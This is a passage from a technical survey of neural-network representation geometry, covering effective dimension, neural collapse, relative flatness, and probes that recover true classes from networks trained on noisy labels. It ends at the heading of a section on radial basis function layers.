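Yadav took 52 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from 13 architecture families. They had between 1.2 million and 306 million weights and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav passed 2,000 photographs through each network and calculated the effective dimension at each layer. The output effective dimension, d_L, is the value for the final features before classification. Total compression is ln(d_L/d_1), where d_1 is the value for the first layer. A more negative value means stronger compression; a network that goes from 100 dimensions to 10 has a total compression of −2.3.

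| Measure | Photographs | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation after allowing for network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output effective dimension | CIFAR-10 | +0.637 | +0.746 |
| Output effective dimension | ImageNet | +0.499 | +0.669 |
| Total compression | CIFAR-10 | −0.641 | −0.720 |
| Total compression | ImageNet | −0.649 | −0.709 |

The accuracy is presumably ImageNet accuracy in every row, because a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes can't label CIFAR-10 photographs directly. To control for network size, Yadav predicted accuracy and output effective dimension from the logarithm of the number of weights, then correlated the residuals. A correlation of 0.746 means output effective dimension accounts for about 56% of the remaining variation in accuracy.

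For a given first layer, a higher output dimension means less compression, yet accurate networks had both a higher output dimension and more compression. This is possible only if their first layers also had a much higher effective dimension. The correlation between accuracy and compression may therefore reflect how designers build the first layer more than how networks process information.

Effective dimension helps predict a network's accuracy when its size is known, but this correlation across architectures does not show that changing a given network's effective dimension would change its accuracy. The families also differ in layer types, last hidden layer width and training, any of which could affect both effective dimension and accuracy. The 52 networks are not independent observations either. The two SqueezeNets have accuracies of 58.1% and 58.2%, and all four ConvNeXts lie between 82.5%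 and 85.8%, so much of the correlation could come from differences between a few families. Yadav also correlated geometry with test accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, and a small network can have low test accuracy because it underfits.

The sign of the correlation between output effective dimension and accuracy depends on the task. Among eight language models that Yadav fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment, those with a higher effective dimension tended to have lower accuracy (r = −0.96). The number of classes may explain this. A linear head needs at most K − 1 directions to tell K classes apart, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The sentiment task has two classes, so one direction is enough, and the most accurate model had an effective dimension of 1.27. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear head can use up to 999 directions.

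### Can added noise show that geometry causes accuracy?

To test for causation, Yadav trained three networks on CIFAR-10 to accuracies between 86% and 88%, then added random noise to their last-layer features at test time. In ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In DenseNet121, it raised the effective dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Across all three networks and noise levels, the changes in dimension and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. Four kinds of noise gave similar correlations in ResNet-18, and Yadav concludes that the relationship is causal.

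This conclusion does not follow, because noise affects effective dimension and accuracy separately. It adds variance in every direction, which raises the effective dimension. For example, noise with a variance of 1 turns variances of 4, 1 and 1 into 5, 2 and 2, which raises the effective dimension from 2 to 2.45. Noise also pushes some feature vectors across the boundary between classes, which lowers accuracy. Effective dimension would therefore rise as accuracy fell even if it had no influence on accuracy. The comparison of 52 networks also found the opposite relationship, with higher accuracy in networks that had a higher output dimension.

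Yadav's figures show that accuracy depends on more than effective dimension. ResNet-18 had almost the same effective dimension with uniform noise (51.7) as with dropout (51.3), but its accuracy fell by 0.43 points with noise and 0.86 points with dropout.

Rescaling the features and adjusting the head's weights to compensate can change the effective dimension without changing any prediction. Suppose again that the features have variances of 4, 1 and 1. If we halve every feature's first coordinate and double the head's weights on it, all scores stay the same, but the variances become 1, 1 and 1, and the effective dimension rises from 2 to 3. Training might still tend to link effective dimension to predictions.

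Yadav also reduced the effective dimension by keeping only the directions with the most variance. Keeping nine of ResNet-18's 512 directions lowered its effective dimension from 9.8 to 8.1. Across all three networks, accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points with nine directions, but fell by 2.1 to 3.2 points with eight. This fits the count of K − 1, since ten classes can require nine directions. The other directions contributed almost nothing to these networks' predictions. But removing them did not improve accuracy, so the experiment gives no evidence that a lower effective dimension helps.

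### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network has fitted its training data. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, 480 models in all. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of the training examples in class k, and μ the average of these class means. As training continued, the networks approached an arrangement with four properties, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse:

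- **Variability collapse.** The feature vectors of each class converge to their class mean μ_k.
- **Even spacing.** The centred means μ_k − μ approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1).
- **Alignment.** The head's weight vectors become proportional to the centred means.
- **Nearest-mean classification.** The head assigns each feature vector to the class with the closest mean.

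For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the centred means are 120° apart and form an equilateral triangle. For ten classes the angle is about 96°, and for 1,000 it is barely above 90°. No arrangement has larger equal angles, because if K unit vectors have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c must be at least −1/(K − 1).

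In the sketch of cats, dogs and trucks at the start, the cat and dog centres were only about 41° apart, measured from the average of the three centres. Under neural collapse, all three centres would be equally far apart, so the features would no longer show that cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks.

In practice, collapse is gradual and often incomplete. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. In one setting, networks that had fitted every training label by epoch 10 still had a ratio above 0.076 after 600 epochs of cross-entropy training. Rupa switched to squared loss after the first 200 epochs to bring the ratio below 0.01. Weight decay that was too weak or too strong prevented collapse.

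Some structure in the last layer also remains uneven. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks on four image datasets and found the usual clustering. On CIFAR-10, their measure of the spread within classes fell from 21.3 to 0.034. They also calculated which hidden units tended to vary together within each class. These patterns of correlation became less consistent within each class, and the distances between the patterns of different classes remained very uneven. Correlations ignore scale, so they can reveal structure in the small variations that remain once the features have nearly converged. The researchers describe their results as purely correlational.

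### Why training favours this arrangement

Theorists usually explain neural collapse with a model that ignores the images and the feature extractor. They assume that a large network can place each training example anywhere in feature space, so they minimise the loss directly over the feature vectors and the head's weights. They replace weight decay with a penalty on their squared lengths.

The penalty explains why examples of the same class come together. For a fixed head, the loss of one example plus the penalty is a bowl-shaped function of its feature vector, with a single lowest point. That point depends only on the label, so all examples with the same label end up there.

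The penalty also favours alignment between the head and the class means. If w and z have equal length and point in the same direction, a score w · z of 9 requires each to have a length of 3, and their squared lengths add up to 18. If they were 60° apart, each would need a length of about 4.2, and the sum would be 36.

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, give a short proof of a result that accounts for the even spacing. Suppose that all features of class k lie at a point x_k, that this point is also the head's weight vector for the class, and that every x_k has length one. In the simplest case, the cross-entropy loss for class k is then

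ln(e + Σ_{j≠k} exp(x_j · x_k)) − 1.

By Jensen's inequality, a sum of exponentials with a given average exponent is smallest when all the exponents are equal. Applying the inequality again across classes shows that the average loss is lowest when the x_k sum to zero. Together, these conditions make every dot product equal to −1/(K − 1). For three classes, the average loss is then 0.37, compared with 0.47 if cats and dogs were only 60° apart and the trucks lay opposite them.

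Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, summarises a stronger result that Zhu and colleagues proved for the case where lengths are free and the penalty applies. Every solution with the lowest penalised loss has the evenly spaced arrangement, and at every other point where the gradient is zero, the penalised loss decreases in some direction. Training is therefore unlikely to get stuck elsewhere. However, this result depends on the assumption of free features. Alqithami also notes that Súkeník and colleagues extended the model to several layers and found cases where an arrangement with fewer dimensions has a lower penalised loss than neural collapse.

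Even spacing also requires at least K − 1 dimensions. ResNet-18 has 512 features, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Alcala and colleagues analyse the case where the number of classes is between d + 2 and 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. ResNet-18 on ImageNet falls within this range. In the limit where only the closest competing class matters, the best arrangements are those in which all class vectors are at least 90° apart. One of them places the vectors along the coordinate axes in both directions.

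### Collapse with wrong or random labels

The free-feature model has the same solution whether the labels are correct or shuffled, provided the network is still flexible enough to place every example freely. Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels, even though they then classified new photographs no better than chance, so we would expect such networks to collapse eventually too. Accordingly, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) conjecture in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that collapse on the training data occurs for every training set with at least two labels.

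Under complete collapse, a cat image mislabelled "truck" would have the same last-layer features as the real trucks, so distances in that layer could no longer reveal the error. Experiments with probes suggest that earlier layers may retain more information about the true class.

Alqithami summarises work by Hong and Ling on two conditions that matter in shallow networks, the architecture and the strength of the class signal relative to the noise. When the signal is weak, collapse can accompany poor generalisation. For example, suppose each input image consists of a faint class pattern and strong noise in so many dimensions that no two images have similar noise. A network can bring all the training images of cats to one point by fitting the noise in each of them. A new cat image has different noise, so only the faint pattern can move it towards that point.

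### Collapse on new data

Papyan and colleagues originally claimed that neural collapse improves generalisation. They observed that test error fell during the final phase of training, while the features were collapsing. But they had chosen the learning rate that gave the lowest test error in the last epoch, which favours runs that kept improving until the end. Any other change late in training could equally explain the improvement.

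Hui and colleagues object that most experiments and theorems concern only the training data. They distinguish three conditions in the limit of long training:

| Condition | Requirement | Would it ensure good predictions on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Train collapse | Every training example reaches the point for its label | No |
| Weak test collapse | Every new example reaches one of the K points | No, it may be the wrong point |
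| Strong test collapse | Every new example reaches the point for its most probable class | Yes |

Strong test collapse is an unrealistic goal because its definition covers training sets of every size. Even a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify all new ones as well as possible. Weak test collapse is achievable, but it doesn't show that a network generalises well. One can add layers to any classifier that replace its features with a code for the predicted class, and every new example then lands on one of K points, however bad the predictions are.

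None of the three conditions is necessary for generalisation either. Hui and colleagues point to models that see each training example at most once. These models don't fit their training data closely enough to collapse, but they can match the test performance of models that collapse.

In their experiments, the features of ResNet-18 collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set but not on the test set. Larger training sets led to more collapse on test data and less on training data. However, a test of strong collapse partly measures the error rate. If 5% of the test images in each of ten classes landed exactly on the points of other classes, and the rest landed on their own class's point, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance would still be about 0.12.

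Hui and colleagues also found cases where more collapse on the training data made the features less useful for a new task. This can happen when the new task depends on distinctions that the first task didn't require. If a network trained to separate animals from vehicles maps all animals to one point, no new head can separate cats from dogs using those features.

### A bound based on the spread of new examples

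Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, defend a link between clustering and generalisation. They bound the test error using the spread of new examples within each class. With two classes and no offsets in the head, let m be the distance from the mean feature vector of a class to the decision boundary, on the correct side, and V the variance of new examples around that mean. The share of new examples from that class that the network misclassifies is then at most

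1/(1 + m²/V).

If m is 3, the bound is 10% when V is 1 and about 1.1% when V is 0.1. For more than two classes, the bound is the sum of such terms over the rival classes.

Under this bound, tight clusters are enough for a low error if their means are on the correct sides of the boundary, but they aren't necessary. V includes variance in every direction, whereas only movement towards the boundary can change a prediction. If the features vary widely along the boundary, the bound is loose, but the network can still be accurate.

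The bound also concerns new examples, so Sakamoto and Sato need a second result to connect it to collapse on the training set. They show that the difference between the variances on training and new examples shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples per class. However, this result relies on uniform convergence and contains a product of the sizes of all the layers' weights. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that bounds of this type are often vacuous for deep networks.

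Sakamoto and Sato also show that, for networks with squared loss, smooth units and a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, the time needed to fit the data does not depend on the strength of weight decay, but the time needed for collapse is inversely proportional to it. Weight decay one tenth as strong can therefore make collapse take about ten times as long. They use this to explain the delay in generalisation known as grokking.

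They tested the explanation on MNIST digits with a four-layer network whose starting weights were eight times larger than usual, which delays generalisation. The training features collapsed when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted the data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. This agrees with their account, but weight decay affects many properties of a network, so the experiment can't show that collapse caused the improvement.

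### Preventing collapse during training

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, changed the clustering directly. They measured it by adding up, over all pairs of classes c and c′,

(V_c + V_c′)/(2|μ_c − μ_c′|²),

where V_c is the sum of squared distances of the training features from their class mean μ_c. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and subtracted a small multiple of this sum from the loss, which rewards the network for spreading each class out. After a brief fall, the measure rose throughout training, and the angles between class means moved away from even spacing. Training accuracy and validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out photographs) were the same as without the change.

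This experiment is the best evidence that a network can generalise without neural collapse, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. A reward ten times larger made training unstable, and smaller ones had almost no effect. The network reached only about 78% validation accuracy. With data augmentation and a version of ResNet-18 adapted to small images, accuracy was 94%, but the same reward no longer prevented clustering. The experiment therefore does not show that the more accurate network could have reached 94% without clustering.

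Alqithami tried the opposite change, penalising classes that are widely spread relative to the distances between them. The networks learned from 60% of the labels in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and an algorithm chose which examples to label. Over ten runs, the penalty raised average accuracy by 1.7 points for ResNet-50, to 73.4%, and by 1.8 points for ResNet-18, to 73.1%. Encouraging tighter clusters can therefore help a little even if neural collapse is unnecessary. However, the penalty also changes which examples the algorithm selects for labelling, so the geometry may not account for all of the gain.

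### Relative flatness

Han and colleagues argue that flatness, the insensitivity of the loss to small changes in the weights, matters more than collapse. Ordinary measures of flatness have a defect: one can halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next, which leaves the network's outputs the same but changes the measured flatness. Relative flatness corrects for this by taking the size of the weights into account. For the head's weight vectors w_s, it is

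κ = Σ_{s,s′} (w_s · w_s′) tr(H_{s,s′}),

where H_{s,s′} contains the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to w_s and w_s′. Despite the name, a low κ means a flat solution. For cross-entropy loss, Han and colleagues used a simpler formula for each example,

|W|² (1 − Σ_k p_k²) |z|²,

where |W|² is the sum of the squared head weights, p_k are the predicted probabilities and z is the feature vector. The middle factor measures uncertainty. It is zero for a completely confident prediction, and 0.9 if all ten classes of CIFAR-10 get the same probability.

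They first recorded both measures while a small transformer learned modular addition and showed grokking. The clusters began to tighten while the network was still memorising, but κ fell sharply only when accuracy on new cases began to rise. Sakamoto and Sato had found that collapse and generalisation coincided on MNIST. The two studies used different tasks and different measures of clustering, so both results may be right.

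Han and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a reward for a high κ, which pushes the network away from flat solutions. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of the feature vectors at one and limited |W|. The network still fitted nearly all the training labels, but its validation accuracy was about 60%, compared with 78% under normal training. The reward also lowered the validation accuracy of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100, from about 42% to 38%. When they removed the reward halfway through training, validation accuracy recovered, and κ on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

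These results show that this reward harms generalisation, but they don't show that the loss of flatness was responsible. With |W| limited to 50 and features of length one, κ can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. The value of 2,210 is almost at that limit, so the reward must have kept the network close to maximum uncertainty. The networks being compared therefore also differed in confidence. When the researchers removed the reward, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, put it on a declining schedule and introduced weight decay, and these changes could account for part of the recovery.

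Other runs contradict the claim that flatness is necessary:

| Strength of the reward | Limit on the head's weights | Highest possible κ | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 78% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 360 | about 75% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,250 | about 60% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9,000 | about 50%, training accuracy still below 100% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 2,250 | slightly below 78% |

With a limit of 20, κ remained high, but accuracy was only 3 points below normal. With the weaker reward, κ also remained high, and accuracy was almost normal. Accuracy fell further as the limit rose, which suggests that extreme sharpness, or the uncertainty that comes with it, reduces accuracy.

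Scaling up the head's weights also changes relative flatness, without affecting accuracy. The cat photograph from the sketch at the start has a κ of about 10 by the simpler formula. Tripling all the head's weights makes the network more confident, which lowers κ to about 2, but every photograph still gets the same class. Cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the weights in this way once the network fits its data.

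For the same reason, neural collapse leads to flatness. Han and colleagues prove that in a fully collapsed network, κ falls towards zero as the head's weights grow. With ten classes, centred means of length one and head weight vectors of length a, their bound on κ is about 1.5 for a = 10 and 0.0001 for a = 20. This result, too, holds whether or not the labels are correct, so a network that had collapsed onto random labels would count as flat. Han and colleagues accept that flatness alone is not enough. Their theory also requires that the training features represent those of new data, and that nearby points in feature space have the same correct label.

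## What do the features of a network that has fitted wrong labels still contain?

A network that has fitted wrong labels can misclassify most new images even though its hidden layers still separate the true classes well. Researchers detect this with a probe, a simple classifier that they build on the outputs of one layer without changing the network. Latent generalisation is the test accuracy of a probe on a hidden layer, and it can be higher than the network's own test accuracy. The difference is large in several small networks, but features from untrained networks can account for part of it. In ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, probes on the later layers are no more accurate than the network.

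### Probing each layer

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested eight combinations of network and dataset. They replaced training labels at random, as Zhang and colleagues had, with probabilities from 0 to 100%. With ten classes, a probability of 80% makes 72% of the labels wrong. They trained each network three times without early stopping, until it fitted at least 99% of its training labels or reached 500 epochs. Most networks fitted nearly all the labels.

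Their probe, the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), works as follows for a given layer:

1. Pass the training images through the network and record the layer's output vectors.
2. Group these vectors by training label, including the wrong labels.
3. Add the negative of every vector to its group, so that the group is centred on the origin. Then find the directions in which the group varies most, and keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. These directions span the subspace for that class.
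4. Project the output vector of a new image onto each subspace, and measure the angle between the vector and its projection.
5. Return the class with the smallest angle.

For example, if a vector has length 5 and its projections onto the cat and dog subspaces have lengths 4 and 3, the angles are about 37° and 53°, and the probe returns "cat". The probe uses the same images and labels as the network's training.

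Each cell below gives the network's test accuracy, then that of MASC on its best layer, in per cent. The columns show the share of labels replaced.

| Network and dataset | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87.4 / 96.9 | 73.3 / 96.5 | 54.2 / 94.8 | 32.1 / 83.4 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 / 53.4 | 40.4 / 50.2 | 30.6 / 44.9 | 19.7 / 32.4 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 87.5 / 96.1 | 69.4 / 95.2 | 47.1 / 93.6 | 28.3 / 85.2 |
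| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.7 / 83.6 | 61.4 / 81.9 | 43.3 / 80.0 | 25.6 / 73.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 60.5 / 61.9 | 46.2 / 49.0 | 31.0 / 39.3 | 18.3 / 29.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 / 38.0 | 20.5 / 31.4 | 9.6 / 15.9 | 3.4 / 5.0 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 9.7 / 12.4 | 5.4 / 8.4 | 2.0 / 2.9 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 / 67.1 | 51.5 / 62.0 | 34.5 / 57.7 | 20.0 / 43.9 |

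The probe beat the network in 31 of the 32 cases. The gains were largest on digits and clothing, and almost nothing remained on Tiny ImageNet at 80%.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the probe from the true training labels, without changing the networks. At 80% label corruption, the probe's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.8% for the fully connected network on MNIST, and from 43.9% to 65.8% for ResNet-18. It reached 95% on MNIST when the network had trained on entirely random labels. The layers evidently still separated the classes, although anyone who had the true labels could retrain the network instead of using the probe.

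### How much of this comes from training?

A probe can also do well on an untrained network. When Ketha and Ramaswamy applied MASC to networks with random weights, it was more accurate than the fully trained networks' own predictions, except when they had replaced 20% of the labels or fewer. The fair comparison is therefore between probes on trained and untrained features. Training on noisy labels usually improved the probe on at least one layer. But for the fully connected network on MNIST with 80% of the labels replaced, the probe did better on the untrained features, so the 83.4% in the table is not evidence that this network had learned useful features.

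The table also shows the best layer as judged by test accuracy, which someone without correctly labelled images couldn't identify. Choosing when to stop training early has the same difficulty, but early stopping can work at least as well. At its best epoch, the fully connected network on MNIST had a test accuracy above 90% even with 80% of the labels replaced.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked the probes' accuracy during training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's rose together and peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell steeply as it fitted the wrong labels, while the accuracy of probes on the best layers fell less and levelled off. Latent generalisation in these networks therefore seems to be largely left over from early learning.

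A probe that classifies new images well may still fail to recover the true labels of the training images. Ketha and Ramaswamy used MASC to relabel the noisy training sets. At 40% label noise, it corrected 91% of the wrong labels for the convolutional network on MNIST but only 0.4% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, although it had clearly beaten both networks on test images. Training may have moved the features of the mislabelled images towards their wrong classes. The probe may also have fitted the wrong labels itself, because each subspace nearly contains the vectors used to build it. MASC could also fit wrong labels closely on AlexNets that had trained only on correct ones, which supports the second explanation.

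Retraining on the new labels improved test accuracy for the three convolutional networks and for the fully connected network on MNIST. It made little difference for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 20%, relabelling nearly doubled the number of wrong labels, and retraining lowered test accuracy.

### Replacing the head with one vector per class

MASC can't replace a linear head directly. If p₁, …, p_m are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace for a class, choosing the smallest angle is the same as choosing the class with the largest value of

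(z · p₁)² + … + (z · p_m)²,

which is quadratic in the feature vector z. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore designed a linear probe, the vector linear probe intermediate-layer classifier (VeLPIC):

1. Group the training vectors by label and add their negatives, as in MASC.
2. For each class k, keep only the direction of greatest variance, as a vector v_k of length one.
3. Check which way v_k points. If the average of v_k · z over the original training vectors of that class is negative, reverse v_k.
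4. For a new image, return the class with the largest v_k · z.

This has the same form as a linear head without offsets. If the probe is applied to the last hidden layer, one can therefore make the network's predictions match the probe's by replacing each weight vector w_k with v_k and setting every offset to zero. The feature extractor stays the same.

When Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the head late in training, test accuracy rose immediately in most of the networks. In several of them, accuracy on the noisy training labels fell to about the share of labels that were correct, which would be 64% on a ten-class dataset with 40% of labels redrawn at random. We would expect this if the new head predicted the true class for nearly every training image. In those networks, the original head must have been responsible for much of the fit to the wrong labels, because the features of mislabelled images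 still pointed towards their true classes.

Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the head after 40 epochs, then trained the whole network on the same noisy labels for another 60, with one run per setting. After the initial improvement, test accuracy usually declined again, though in many cases it stayed above that of an uninterrupted run. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, it ended below the uninterrupted run. The new head's weights were free to change, so it could learn the wrong labels again. A restriction built into the head, however, would apply throughout training. VeLPIC's class vectors resemble the prototypes of an RBF layer, but VeLPIC compares directions, while an RBF layer compares distances.

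### The exception: ResNet-18

Replacing the head did not help ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it lowered test accuracy when fewer labels were wrong. No probe that Ketha and Ramaswamy tried on the network's later layers was more accurate than the network itself, so there was no extra accuracy for a new head to recover.

The large gains for ResNet-18 in the table come from its early layers, which have 16,384 outputs. With many wrong labels, MASC applied to these layers was more accurate before training than the network was at its best epoch. In the layer before the first residual block, MASC's accuracy barely changed during training. These gains therefore reflect information already available from the images and random filters, and provide little evidence about what the network learned from noisy labels.

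VeLPIC did much worse than MASC on these early layers, possibly because a single direction can't describe a class there. Some other linear probe might do better. Dropout before the final layer made no significant difference.

It is unclear why the later layers of ResNet-18 differ from those of the smaller networks. Neural collapse onto the wrong labels could also distort the features of new images, but Ketha and Ramaswamy did not measure it. ResNet-18 is closer to current image classifiers than the smaller networks are, so head replacement may not work as well in practice as it did in the smaller networks.

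### Why might averaging over a class resist wrong labels?

Ketha and Ramaswamy conjecture, but have not tested, that the results come from a difference in how the methods use the training labels. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, learns by minimising its loss on those labels, so it benefits from reproducing the wrong ones. MASC and VeLPIC use the labels only to form groups and then describe each group as a whole.

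A simplified calculation shows how the effect could arise. Suppose that the classes are equally common, that a random class replaces each label with probability p, and that an image's features do not depend on its label. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of the images that truly belong to class k, and μ the average over all images. The images labelled k then have the average

(1 − p)μ_k + pμ.

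All the class averages move the same fraction of the way towards the overall average, so their arrangement shrinks but keeps its shape. In the sketch of cats, dogs and trucks, p = 0.6 moves the cat centre from (4, 1) to (2.4, 0.4), the dog centre to (2.4, −0.4) and the truck centre to (−0.8, 0). A photograph at (4, 1) is still closest to the cat centre. VeLPIC uses the main direction of a group instead of its average, but the two point almost the same way when the average is long compared with the spread around it.

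This protection depends on the errors being random. If annotators labelled 60% of the cats "dog" and 60% of the dogs "cat", the average for each label would be closer to the other class, and the probe would confuse the two. The calculation also fails once training has moved mislabelled images towards the classes they were wrongly assigned.

The experimental support is mixed. Ketha and Ramaswamy compared MASC with five other probes, including logistic regression, nearest class mean and a vote among five nearest neighbours. The probes had broadly similar accuracies and none was consistently best, though nearest class mean usually beat MASC on the convolutional networks. In the follow-up, VeLPIC almost always beat logistic regression late in training when many labels were wrong, but logistic regression did better on ResNet-18 with 20% of the labels replaced.

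### Where in the network does memorisation happen?

An earlier paper, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020), also found that different layers respond differently to random labels. The researchers trained networks on randomly labelled images, then on different images with new labels. In one experiment, they used 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and then 25,000 others. The networks often learned the second set faster than networks that started from scratch, even after the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size. The random labels contained no information about the classes, so the networks must have learned something about the images themselves.

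Maennel and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs, the first layer's weights come to vary along the same principal directions as the inputs. The proof uses symmetry. Reversing one principal direction doesn't change the distributions of the inputs and starting weights or affect the random labels, so the distribution of the trained weights must have the same symmetry. In a small convolutional network, new random filters drawn with the covariance of the trained ones reproduced almost all of the gain in speed.

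The later layers could have the opposite effect. When the first stage of training slowed the second, many units in these layers stopped responding to new images, which left the network with less usable capacity. Making the layers wider reduced this problem.

Stephenson and colleagues (2021) also concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the later layers, whereas Maini and colleagues (2023) traced it to units scattered through the network. The probe results partly support a role for later layers. In the fully connected network on MNIST at 40% label noise, MASC on the second hidden layer returned the true class for over 90% of the training digits. Only 64% of the labels were correct, so it must have recovered the true class for at least 26 of the 36 wrongly labelled digits in every hundred. On the later layers of many networks, the probe nearly reproduced the noisy labels. However, a probe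 can only show which layers contain information about a label, not which units the network needs to produce it.

### How label noise changes the features

Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared networks trained on clean and noisy labels without using a probe. Their measure, the information imbalance, tests whether images that are close together in one feature space A are also close in another space B. For each of N images, they find its nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank by distance in B, with the closest image ranked zero. The imbalance is

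Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank.

With 2,000 images, an average rank of 20 gives an imbalance of 0.02, so A predicts the neighbours in B well. Unrelated spaces have an average rank of about 1,000 and an imbalance of about 1. The imbalance can differ between the two directions. If it is lower from A to B than from B to A, A is the more informative space.

Umar and colleagues trained networks of many widths, with one hidden layer for 4,000 MNIST digits and four convolutional stages for CIFAR-10. As width increased, the imbalance between the hidden features of clean and noisy networks approached zero in both directions, so moderate label noise hardly affected the last hidden layer of the widest networks. However, the hidden features predicted the neighbours in the final scores less well when the labels were noisy, so most of the damage appeared in the last step. This agrees with the success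 of head replacement in small networks. But they measured the features of test images, so the result doesn't show where mislabelled training images lie in feature space. They also suggest that the features of very wide networks resemble random features, which would make it less surprising that noise hardly changes them.

Entirely random labels harmed the features more. In the networks with one hidden layer, features learned from random labels were less useful for classifying digits than features from random weights. But in the deeper networks of Ketha and Ramaswamy, a probe built from true labels did better on at least one trained layer than on the untrained network. The difference may arise because the deeper networks offered several layers to choose from. A network trained on random labels may also learn faster afterwards and still have poorer features, since Maennel and colleagues found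 a case where learning was faster but final test accuracy on real labels was lower.

Features can start to change before the network predicts the wrong labels. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) tracked 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images while training ResNet-18 on data in which 25% or 50% of the images had been selected for random relabelling. They compared 300 correctly labelled and 300 wrongly labelled images using persistent homology, which detects loops in a cloud of points. The method connects all points closer together than a threshold, then gradually raises the threshold so that loops form and later fill in. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of the threshold ranges over which the loops last.

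At epoch 10, there was no detectable difference between the groups. At epoch 50, the total persistence of the wrongly labelled group was 1.29 times that of the correctly labelled group at the lower noise level and 1.37 times at the higher one. It was higher in all eight runs at each level, and the difference remained in measures that ignore the overall scale of the features. Yet the network still predicted the original class for 71–79% of the wrongly labelled images and the assigned wrong label for only 7–11%.

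The difference in persistence between the groups may come from simpler properties than loops, such as how widely the features spread. When Sun and colleagues compared each group with artificial points that had the same class averages and covariances, the excess persistence over those points did not differ detectably between the groups. The average length of the feature vectors estimated the overall noise level slightly better than persistence did, explaining 93.6% of the variation on average compared with 90.8%. Both measures describe groups of images, so they can't identify individual wrong labels.

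Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much of the label noise reaches a network's predictions. Let Y be the true class, Ỹ the noisy label and Ŷ the prediction. Their measure is

I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y).

The numerator is the information that the prediction gives about the noisy label once the true class is known. The denominator is the uncertainty about the noisy label given the true class, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST in 89 runs. When they gave some or all of the images a random incorrect label, the measure reached 0.86 to 0.94 on the training images after 200 epochs. On test images with freshly drawn noise it was at most about 0.03, which was consistent with estimation bias. The networks had therefore memorised individual labels rather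 than found a pattern in the noise. In these runs, the measure was close to a lower bound calculated from the accuracies on correctly and wrongly labelled training images, so it gave little information beyond those accuracies.

When every training label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. These labels are still informative, because a digit labelled "7" cannot be a 7. Ruling out one of ten classes provides ln(10/9)/ln 10, or about 4.6%, of the information needed to identify the class, and the test predictions retained 4.0%. When labels were drawn at random from all ten classes, including the true one, the predictions retained only 0.2% and accuracy was 10.1%. A test accuracy near zero can therefore mean that a network has learned something about the true classes.

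## How does a radial basis function layer constrain a classifier?

An RBF layer assigns an input to the class whose prototype, a stored point in feature space, is nearest. In its simplest form, it divides feature space with straight boundaries, as a linear head does. It constrains the classifier through a training loss that penalises features far from their prototype, even when the prediction is right, and by rejecting inputs far from every prototype. A flexible feature extractor can still fit a mislabelled example under both constraints by moving its features close to the wrong prototype.

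### From LeNet-5 to softmax

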